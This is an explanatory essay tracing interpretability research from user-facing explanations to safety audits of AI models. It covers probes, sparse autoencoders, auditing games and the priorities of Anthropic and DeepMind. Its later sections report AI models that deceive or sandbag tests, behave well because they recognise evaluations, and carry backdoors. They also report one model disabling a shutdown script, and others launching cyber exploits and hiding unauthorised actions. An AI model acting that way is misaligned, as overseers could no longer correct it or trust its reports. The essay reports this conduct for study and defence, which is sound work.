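# How the goals of AI interpretability moved from user trust to safety assurance

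## What interpretability was first expected to provide

Interpretability research tries to make machine-learning models understandable to people. The field grew quickly in the 2010s, as models began to inform decisions in medicine, lending and criminal justice, and its first goals came from those settings. Users wanted reasons to trust a model, scientists wanted to learn from it, and people whose cases were scored by it wanted fair treatment. Researchers at AI laboratories later applied interpretability to safety, seeking evidence that a powerful general-purpose model has no hidden aims and will not cause serious harm.

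Most of the models in question are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. An input, such as a sentence or a scan, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer combines those numbers using its own parameters, applies a simple non-linear step and passes the result to the next layer, until the last one produces an output. Researchers call the intermediate results activations. Training compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and adjusts the parameters slightly each time to reduce the error. As Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn", so no person writes the rules that the finished network follows.

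Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe an odd situation in which a researcher knows every parameter of a network, can compute its output for any input, can repeat an experiment exactly and can change any internal value at will, and still does not understand the system. The parameters determine each multiplication, but a person cannot read from them why the network classifies one scan as cancerous and another as healthy, or what it will do with a kind of scan that was not in its training data.

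### Five reasons to want an explanation

Early papers often called a model interpretable without defining the word. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examined what researchers wanted from interpretability and found several different aims. Developers normally test a model on examples held back from training, using only its predictions and the right answers. Lipton observed that, in each case, the demand for interpretability arises when performance on such a test does not reflect the real-world consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants a hiring algorithm to pick productive people ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to maximise. The 2018 version of the paper adds a simpler example. If the only orange objects in a dataset are basketballs, an image classifier might learn to label everything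 orange a basketball and still score well on held-out images from the same dataset.

Lipton sorted the motives into five goals: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good enough test score provides it and an explanation adds nothing. Lipton illustrates a more demanding sense with a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send officers. Someone may trust its forecasts to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the training data, or for its own part in a cycle of over-policing and incarceration.

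Causality is a motive mainly for scientists. These models learn associations, such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, and an unobserved third factor could always explain an association. A researcher who can see which associations a model relies on at least has hypotheses to test by experiment. Informativeness means helping a human decision-maker. A diagnostic model, for example, might point a doctor to similar past cases, which is useful even if it reveals nothing about the model's inner workings. Lipton's example for fair and ethical decision-making is the software that courts use to predict whether a person will reoffend. An accuracy figure offers little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race.

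Transferability is the hope that a model will keep working when conditions differ from those in its training data. People sometimes change the conditions on purpose, as when borrowers request higher credit limits to improve their debt ratio and so their credit score. Using the model can also change the conditions, which Lipton illustrated with a study of pneumonia patients.

### The pneumonia model

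Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. In the mid-1990s a project involving several institutions tried to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up one weighted term per patient characteristic. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen patient who survived; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.)

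The project also tried a system that learned explicit if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their risk. Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the problem, because their records contained the same pattern.

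The researchers inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma rule from the training records, though nobody had observed it inside them. They knew several ways to repair this fault, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they might have similar faults that no one had thought to look for. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia may also receive unusually aggressive care, so a network could have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a form that a person could correct by changing a single weight.

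Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 characteristics for each, to find out whether a readable model had to be a weaker one. Their model computes risk as a sum of separate terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, g is a fixed transformation and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve for one characteristic, such as age, which a doctor can look at and redraw, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of characteristics. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a less readable method. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier and more aggressive care. For this task, at least, a readable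 model did not have to be less accurate, though a table of 46 patient characteristics is far easier to read than the pixels of an image or the words of a document.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

The curves in that model let a person see how it works, which Lipton calls transparency. He distinguishes this from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works.

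Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency. The strictest, simulatability, requires that a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability requires only that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for example a proof that it always converges to a single solution. Lipton used these distinctions to challenge the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

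Developers can apply post-hoc explanations to an opaque model without giving up any accuracy. One kind is a saliency map, which highlights the regions of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Another comes from a second model trained to describe the first model's decisions in words. A third is a small, readable linear model fitted to a large model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. All of them can mislead. Moving one pixel may produce a very different saliency map, and a system that generates explanations to satisfy users may produce plausible but false ones. Lipton compares this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when those words disguised racial or gender discrimination. People's accounts of their own decisions may generally be post-hoc in this sense, which makes human judgement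 an awkward standard for transparency.

### Whom the explanations were for

A year after Lipton's paper, *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defined an interpretable system as one that can explain or present things "in understandable terms to a human". The paper argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, so that nobody can fully optimise or measure what they care about. An explanation lets a person see and judge the effects of that gap.

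Incompleteness in this sense is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify their uncertainty about a missile's position and reason with it, but they cannot do that for a notion of fairness that no one has managed to write down. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that some systems, such as postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, need no explanation, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because long experience has already validated the system. The situations they list as needing explanation include scientific understanding, trade-offs between privacy and prediction quality, and safety, where a system is too complex to test completely.

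They also asked how anyone could tell a good explanation from a bad one, since much of the literature relied on "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real experts on the real task, for instance by checking whether doctors diagnose better with the explanation than without it.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks and often lay people. The experimenter might show someone an explanation and an input, and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.
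- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations on a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few terms a model contains.

The stand-in is only as reliable as the evidence that people find such models easier to understand, so even the evaluation without people depends on earlier experiments with people.

Doctors were the most obvious audience for explanations, which they would often have to absorb quickly at a bedside. A loan applicant wanted to know why they had been refused, so they could make a stronger application next time or contest a mistaken premise. Courts needed assurance about predictions that affected whom to detain. Regulators had begun to write explanation into law. New European Union rules, due to apply from 2018, appeared to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affected them, although Lipton noted that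 no one had settled what form it should take or how to prove it correct "and not merely appeasing". Scientists had more time and a broader question. An astronomer might want to know which features govern the formation of galaxies in general, rather than in one case.

These people were usually dealing with a model that did one narrow task and produced an easily stated output, such as a risk score. They had no reason to suspect that it was hiding anything.

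### Three grades of method

Methods for studying a model differ in how far inside it they go, as the following example shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model may take the same two steps, or it may have memorised the sentence.

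A behavioural, or black-box, method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes out. A tester could replace Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, see the answer change to Sacramento, and repeat the test with hundreds of cities. The results would show how reliably the model names state capitals, but they would be weak evidence of how it reaches its answers, because a model with enough memorised facts would give the same ones.

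An activation-reading method extracts information from the model's internal numbers without explaining how the model computes with them. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property. The most common form computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at some layer, w and b are values the researcher fits on labelled examples, and σ converts the result into a probability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A researcher could train a probe on sentences that do and do not concern Texas, then apply it while the model reads the prompt about Dallas. A high reading would show that information about Texas is present at that layer, though the model might not use it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore say that activations represent a property only if they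 meet two further conditions, which a probe alone cannot establish. Removing the information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting it must be able to make the model mistake one thing for another.

A mechanistic method explains a behaviour by the internal parts that produce it and how they interact. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens this to decompiling a program, which turns machine code back into something a programmer can read. "White-box method" is a broader term for any method that uses a model's internals, whether it reads activations or explains mechanisms. The parts are hard to find. Most individual neurons (the single units of a layer) in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them less suitable as parts than they first appear.

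*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed an explanation called superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activations are roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. Features stored this way interfere somewhat, because when one is active, others appear weakly active too.

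Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network whose features were active most of the time kept only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, the network stored extra ones in overlapping directions, because two rare features seldom occur together and so seldom interfere. A purely linear network never did this. The experiment used toy models and artificial data, and it does not show how closely large networks resemble those models. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without firmly committing to any.

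If superposition does occur in large models, researchers need a way to pull the features apart again. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It turns the activations h into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds h as a weighted sum of dictionary directions. A typical training objective is to minimise

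‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where ĥ is the rebuilt version and λ sets how heavily the training penalises the use of many features at once. Researchers then label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, sparse autoencoders had extracted features from models with billions of parameters, and some researchers hoped to rest claims about safety on the resulting lists. The method builds in an assumption, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, namely that features really are rarely active and really do lie along directions.

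Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to answer the question about Dallas. They traced how features influenced one another as the model processed the prompt, and found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour the output "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features in the original model weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unaffected. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on the features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does take the intermediate step of identifying Texas, although it also uses a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they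 have tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

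## How the stated goals changed between 2018 and 2026

Tracing the steps a model takes to reach an answer is far more work than telling a loan applicant why a bank refused them, and many of the researchers who took up that work wanted to make AI safer rather than explain decisions to users. An early statement of this aim is *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), in which the safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah thought interpretability could help make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Olah was then leading an interpretability group at OpenAI called the Clarity team. Hubinger wrote the post after long exchanges with Olah, but he warned that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

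### Olah's four uses

Olah put auditing first. Before releasing a system, its developers would examine it with every interpretability tool they had to find out what it had learned. If it had learned a dangerous substitute for the intended goal, they could discard it and train another. Hubinger calls this a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second attempt. Ideally, developers would audit throughout development as well. Such an audit should catch faults like the asthma rule in the pneumonia project. The researchers there found the rule only because a second, readable system had learned it from the same records, whereas Olah wanted to find such faults in the network itself.

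The Clarity team measured its progress with an exercise called the auditing game. One researcher alters a trained network, for instance so that it classifies images containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A second researcher has to work out exactly what the first one did, using only interpretability tools and without looking at the images the network gets wrong. Seeing a few pets labelled as rifles would make the answer easy to guess, but the developers of a real system may never try the input that triggers its fault. Olah wanted tools that would find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky", and the game can be used to score them because the first researcher knows the answer.

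Hubinger's condition for all auditing of this sort is that the AI must not be actively trying to deceive the tools. An image classifier with a few switched labels meets this condition easily. Success in the original game therefore shows that the tools can find an unconcealed fault, but not how well they would work on a capable model that was hiding one. Later researchers played the game with language models that had hidden objectives, which is closer to the case that worries people in AI safety.

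Olah's second use for interpretability was deliberate design. Most researchers in 2019 improved their models by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raised a benchmark score. Olah hoped they could instead work from understanding why a model succeeds, which would give them a better idea of where it would fail. He also expected attitudes to change, and compared this to bridge building. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have watched someone analyse the structure properly, they will notice when a bridge hasn't been analysed.

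The third use was feedback on process. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its outputs. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article by Olah and others, had suggested that people could also rate how the model reached a decision. Olah compared this to asking students to show their work. The article also warned that training a model to look right when viewed through an interpretability tool may teach it to fool the tool. The tool would then be of little use for a later audit, so the first and third uses can conflict.

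Olah's last suggestion was to use models as microscopes. Developers would train a model to predict a large body of data, look inside it to see what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of building an agent to act in the world. In Olah's example, Google Translate gives its users translations, but a microscope would give them access to all the knowledge of language stored in the system. This use is close to the scientific motive that Lipton had described three years earlier. Olah accepted that agents would probably outcompete microscopes, and he placed most of his hope in the other three uses.

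Auditing, design and feedback serve the people who build AI, and microscopes serve scientists. None of these uses requires a patient or a borrower to see an explanation, but all of them require that people can understand a large network very thoroughly. Olah was more confident that this was possible than many others in AI safety. He thought that with enough effort researchers could translate a whole network into readable code that was faithful to the original, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He also expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, because weak models have muddled concepts. His example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is more interpretable than the older AlexNet, which is far from being evidence about AGI. He guessed that beyond roughly human-level performance, networks' concepts would stay sharp but become alien to people.

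### Backdoors and unexpected abilities

Two years later, the list of things to look for had grown. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), by four researchers at UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, set out research problems for the machine-learning community. The researchers expected that organisations like those that run nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers might one day operate AI systems. Such operators need to know what their equipment can do, and the paper described two ways in which they might not know, under the heading of hidden functionality.

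A backdoor is a fault that an attacker plants during training and can set off later. For example, a face-recognition system that controls the entrance to a building might work perfectly except that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. Developers train models on material from the internet, so a few carefully made images or sentences on a public website may be enough.

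The other is an ability that nobody intended or noticed. An early model that classified handwritten digits could do little else, so its developers had no reason to list its abilities. Larger versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, learned arithmetic although nobody had explicitly taught it to them. Users of one image generator discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved the pictures. These abilities are harmless, but a model could also learn to give instructions for building a bomb without its developers intending or noticing it.

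Hendrycks and colleagues also considered that a model might learn to deceive people, a possibility the auditing game had left out. The model might do this without malice, because deception wins it more human approval, and a model that plans well could hide the deception from its monitors. They pointed to simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while an experimenter was monitoring them, and to the Volkswagen cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

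Interpretability was only a small part of the remedies they proposed. They wanted large research groups to run behavioural tests for many hazardous abilities, such as carrying out a malicious user's code or writing convincing falsehoods on any topic. A "more whitebox approach" would predict what a model can do from its parameters alone, and so might reveal abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. Researchers could check a detection method by implanting a known flaw and seeing whether the method finds it, as in the auditing game. Finding dangerous capabilities was therefore not at first a goal for mechanistic methods in particular. It became more closely tied to them in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues suggested in their paper on superposition that a full list of a model's features might one day support claims about its safety.

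### Anthropic's case for interpretability

Olah left OpenAI with Dario Amodei and others to found Anthropic, which made interpretability a central part of its work. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains why. Nobody knew how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so the company planned for a range of cases. In the easiest case, existing training methods are largely sufficient. In the hardest, no method works, and nobody should build very advanced systems. The cases in between involve problems that developers can solve by refining current methods, and somewhat harder problems for which mechanistic interpretability seemed the most promising approach.

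Anthropic placed interpretability in alignment science, which studies whether models are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend, and whether current training methods will keep working as models become more capable. The company hoped that this research would help to detect deception or power-seeking. If a model was safe, its developers could use the findings to show that. If the alignment problem proved unsolvable, Anthropic would have to use them to persuade the world's institutions to stop anyone from building dangerous systems. Lipton's doctors and judges wanted grounds for relying on a model, whereas Anthropic might also need grounds for not building one. Olah's essay *Interpretability Dreams*, from the same year, also called for assurance about a model's worst behaviour, not only its average behaviour.

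In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company wanted to give a model something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems. The scan would check for tendencies to lie or seek power and for vulnerability to jailbreaks, in which users trick the model past its safeguards. It would also identify the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Amodei imagined developers alternating between scans and training, much as a doctor might scan a patient, prescribe a drug and scan again to see whether it is working. He wrote that scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models.

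Amodei argued for examining models' internals because the alternatives are weak. He wrote that testing a model for deception through its behaviour is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by happening on one that works, and there are a huge number of possible tricks. A clear view of the model's internals might let them block all jailbreaks systematically and describe what dangerous knowledge the model has. Some people find the arguments about deceptive AI compelling and others find them laughable. Amodei thought this was partly because nobody had caught a model being deceptive outside artificial experiments.

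Amodei acknowledged that the tools fell far short. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, but he believed that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean the company had found around 3% of them. He said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic's official goal had an earlier deadline. The company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers elsewhere already had similar uses in mind, such as watching a model for unsafe reasoning in real time and improving the attacks that testers use to probe it.

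### Google DeepMind gives up on complete understanding

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced a change of direction on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, much as Olah had hoped to do in 2019. It now aimed to make progress on specific problems that matter for the safe arrival of AGI, using any method that worked. The summary of Nanda's interview with Robert Wiblin describes the field's most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

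The team also cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which had taken up much of 2024. It had judged them by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations from a given number of features. Perfect accuracy would have been valuable, but the researchers could not tell how useful it was to reduce the error without eliminating it. They learned more by testing the method on practical tasks. They expected probes that used sparse-autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. Attempts to make a model forget selected knowledge were similarly disappointing. Nanda and colleagues still recommend sparse autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to look for. When researchers already know what they are looking for, they do better to collect examples of it and study those.

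The team proposed organising research around what it calls proxy tasks, instead of aiming for complete understanding. A researcher starts with something that would help with future systems, such as finding their hidden goals, and then picks a task on today's models that has a checkable answer. In one of the team's examples, researchers train a model to have a known goal and ask other researchers to find it without telling them what it is. This is Olah's auditing game with a goal instead of mislabelled pets. The team admits that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

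The other part of the proposal is to try the simplest method first. The team had studied why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a set of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found signs of confusion about which instruction took priority, although the behaviour looked like self-preservation. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did not need to examine its activations.

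Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show what work on a model's internals can add. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the activations from just two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. They then subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better at finding the direction. Nanda and colleagues concluded that researchers can do something useful for safety while understanding very little of how a model works. However, the 8% figure is valid only if the steering removed nothing except the awareness of being tested. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty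 of such work, since a change in behaviour may be a side effect of the intervention.

The team changed course partly for technical reasons. Sparse autoencoders still left substantial errors, which showed no sign of going away. When researchers switch off one component of a network, other components may compensate, which makes the result hard to interpret. Recent models also write long passages of reasoning and carry out tasks over many steps, whereas most interpretability techniques suit a single short output. The team wanted its work to pay off within about ten years, and it especially valued results within two to five years because it thought AGI might arrive by then. Current models also offered better research opportunities because they show behaviour that earlier ones did not, such as scheming and evaluation awareness.

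The team did not rule out that complete reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time and investment. It called the approach one bet among several and asked people to judge it by its results on practical tasks.

### Anthropic turns to present-day problems

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar move a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). It said that its main work had been a long-term effort to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the previous year it had moved towards research it expected to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

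The team now concentrates on two practical problems: detecting misaligned thinking that a model does not put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour after it has happened. It still does some basic science, including work on how models think at several levels of abstraction and how the effects of training carry over to new situations.

Lindsey begins with demand for the team's help, whereas the DeepMind researchers wrote about their disappointment with earlier work. Models increasingly reason without writing the steps down, so people who read only their outputs and written reasoning may miss more. Claude and other AI systems have also launched cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" and which circumstances drove its decision,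 and they have to explain the answer in terms the public can follow. Developers also need to predict the effects of their training, since efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The audit Olah described in 2019 was meant to take place before a model's release. Anthropic's new priorities extend interpretability work to models in use and to the investigation of incidents afterwards. They also require less understanding. A monitor that raises an alarm when certain activations appear may be useful even if nobody can explain how the model computes with them, and steering worked on Sonnet 4.5 without that explanation. The two teams have kept the safety goals but are less committed to the complete mechanistic account that was once supposed to achieve them.

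Some researchers think it is a mistake to choose projects by their expected effect. One commenter on the DeepMind post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will change the world, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have done so before developing their theories. The analogy is fair, but it does not help a laboratory tell a future breakthrough from a project that will never lead anywhere. The DeepMind team addresses that problem by letting researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then having them look for a task that tests what they have found.

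Nick Cammarata, who studied image models with Olah in 2019 and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, replies more directly to the technical pessimism. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the tangled neurons in InceptionV1. Ordinary improvements to the network's design, with no change in its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost none. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of the cases had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

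Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as a single job. If he is right, researchers could study a network's own neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. That would largely remove one of the obstacles on the DeepMind team's list. Researchers would still have to explain how billions of readable parts combine to produce a decision.

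### Who was already using explanations

Developers were already the main users of explanations by 2019, although these statements, read in order, suggest that interpretability began as a service to users and became a tool for developers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Machine-learning engineers were the most common users of the explanations, mainly to debug models and check them before release.

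Of the eight deployments the study lists, five served engineers. The other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None gave explanations to the people the model was used to judge. Most of the organisations in the second set of interviews belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI, so the proportions may not hold for industry as a whole. But these organisations had some declared interest in responsible AI.

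The interviewees had practical reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Explanations often reflected coincidental patterns in the data and contradicted what subject experts believed. Such a contradiction can help an engineer find a fault, but it would only confuse a customer. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked exposing private data. At least one organisation treated explainability as a formality, according to a research scientist who said that senior managers had pushed for it.

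Financial companies were also already auditing models before release. Their risk and legal teams had to review every model internally, and data scientists told Bhatt and colleagues that explanations would help them with these reviews. For example, they wanted to see whether a small change in a borrower's details produced an unexpectedly large change in the result.

These reviews had less to cover than the audits Olah proposed. The techniques in use explained one prediction at a time, most often by scoring how much each input had contributed to it. No interviewee reported deploying a technique that explains a model as a whole. A bank whose model only scores loans can learn much of what it needs by checking individual predictions. The developer of a general-purpose model has to decide whether to release it when it will receive millions of requests nobody has foreseen, and may also have to consider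 whether the model is behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

The older goals persisted alongside the newer ones. In the essay where he called for an MRI for AI, Amodei also complains that companies cannot use opaque models for mortgage assessments, because the law requires lenders to explain those decisions. He gives scientific insight as another reason for interpretability research, since models can predict DNA and protein sequences well without showing biologists why the patterns occur. Research on explanations for ordinary products has also continued. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) draws on interviews with engineers and product owners who build news recommendation systems at media organisations in several countries. It builds on the finding that engineers mostly use explanations for debugging, and cites later work by Kaur and colleagues, which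 found that data scientists often trust explanation tools too much and misuse them.

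## Which safety goals the early lists leave out

The early papers did discuss safety. Doshi-Velez and Kim put it first in their list of criteria other than task performance, and they cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper whose authors included Amodei and Olah. Lipton discussed people who deliberately manipulate a model's inputs. Some of what the laboratories later asked of interpretability therefore has a precedent in these papers.

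### Safety in the early papers

Doshi-Velez and Kim's entry on safety is about the limits of testing. Engineers cannot test a complex system on every possible input or list every situation in which it might fail, and they may not recognise every bad output. For a semi-autonomous car, the list of necessary tests might never be complete. Explanations can help because a person who can follow the system's reasoning can check whether it is sound.

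They also noted that people might ask different things about the safety of a self-driving car. Someone might just be curious about how it makes decisions. An engineer might want to check a specific list of scenarios, such as the sensor readings that would make it drive off the road by 10 cm. Between these extremes, someone might want to check a general property, such as safe driving in cities, without a complete list of scenarios. This last goal is close to what a laboratory wants to know about a language model before releasing it.

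Their entry on mismatched objectives describes a system that optimises an incomplete version of the real goal, such as a clinical system that might aim to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. The developers chose that objective, so they could in principle notice the gap by rereading it. A hidden objective is harder to find because the model acquired it in training and nobody wrote it down.

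Lipton discusses adversaries under transferability. By 2016 researchers could make an image classifier fail by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Credit applicants could raise their scores by cruder methods, such as opening more accounts, which did not make them better able to repay a loan. FICO, which develops credit scores, and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledged that people could manipulate their ratings. In the discussion of trust, Lipton added that people may care which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model fails only where humans also fail, handing control to it should not make results worse on average.

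| Early passage | Concern | Nearest newer goal |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim on safety | Nobody can test a complex system completely | Assurance about the worst case |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim on mismatched objectives | A system optimises an incomplete stand-in for the real goal | Finding hidden objectives |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim on global interpretability | Someone needs to know which patterns a model has learned in general | Listing dangerous capabilities |
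| Lipton on adversarial environments | People alter inputs to get the result they want | Assurance about the worst case |

Of the safety goals, detecting dangerous capabilities has the loosest match in the early lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind the patterns behind a model's predictions, such as a bias, and neither paper considers abilities the developer does not know about.

### What the laboratories added

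The early papers usually discussed explanations for a doctor, a judge or a loan applicant. The results of a safety audit go to the model's developer, or to an outside body that checks the developer's work. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The change in audience is mostly one of emphasis, since Doshi-Velez and Kim mentioned safety engineers among the people who use explanations, and Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were already the main users. But the people who receive a safety audit need a judgement of the whole model rather than the reason for one decision.

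A bigger change is that the model itself may hide what the auditors are looking for. Lipton wrote mainly about supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, and a model that outputs only a risk score cannot deny anything. The adversaries in the paper are people outside the system. The paper comes closest to discussing a dishonest model when it warns about explanations that are plausible but false.

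Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for preventing harm severe enough to affect humanity as a whole. They point out that a misaligned model may deliberately behave as its testers expect an aligned one to behave, or may "sandbag", deliberately doing badly in a test of dangerous abilities. In either case the tests would give false reassurance. Looking inside the model could in theory avoid this problem, because the processes that produce honest and deceptive behaviour should differ even when the outputs look alike.

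The laboratories also want conclusions that hold for inputs nobody has tried. Suppose a model receives ten million requests a day and fails badly on one in a million. A test on ten thousand ordinary requests would probably show no failures, yet the model would fail about ten times a day, and an attacker who found a reliable trigger could make it fail at will. Doshi-Velez and Kim understood that testing leaves gaps and wanted explanations to make the effects of those gaps visible to a person. That is a much weaker goal than showing that the gaps contain no serious failures.

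An explanation can also satisfy a person without being true. Early researchers were already uneasy about this. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed one experiment in which people choose the better of two explanations, which measures only preference. Another asks people to predict a model's output, and this test is stricter because someone who has misunderstood the model will often predict wrongly. Lipton wanted explanations to make falsifiable claims so that people affected by a decision could contest it.

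Shah and colleagues recount an experiment that supports this caution. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters in some layers of an image classifier with random values, which destroyed what those layers had learned. Some methods still produced much the same saliency maps as before, so those maps did not show what the layers had learned.

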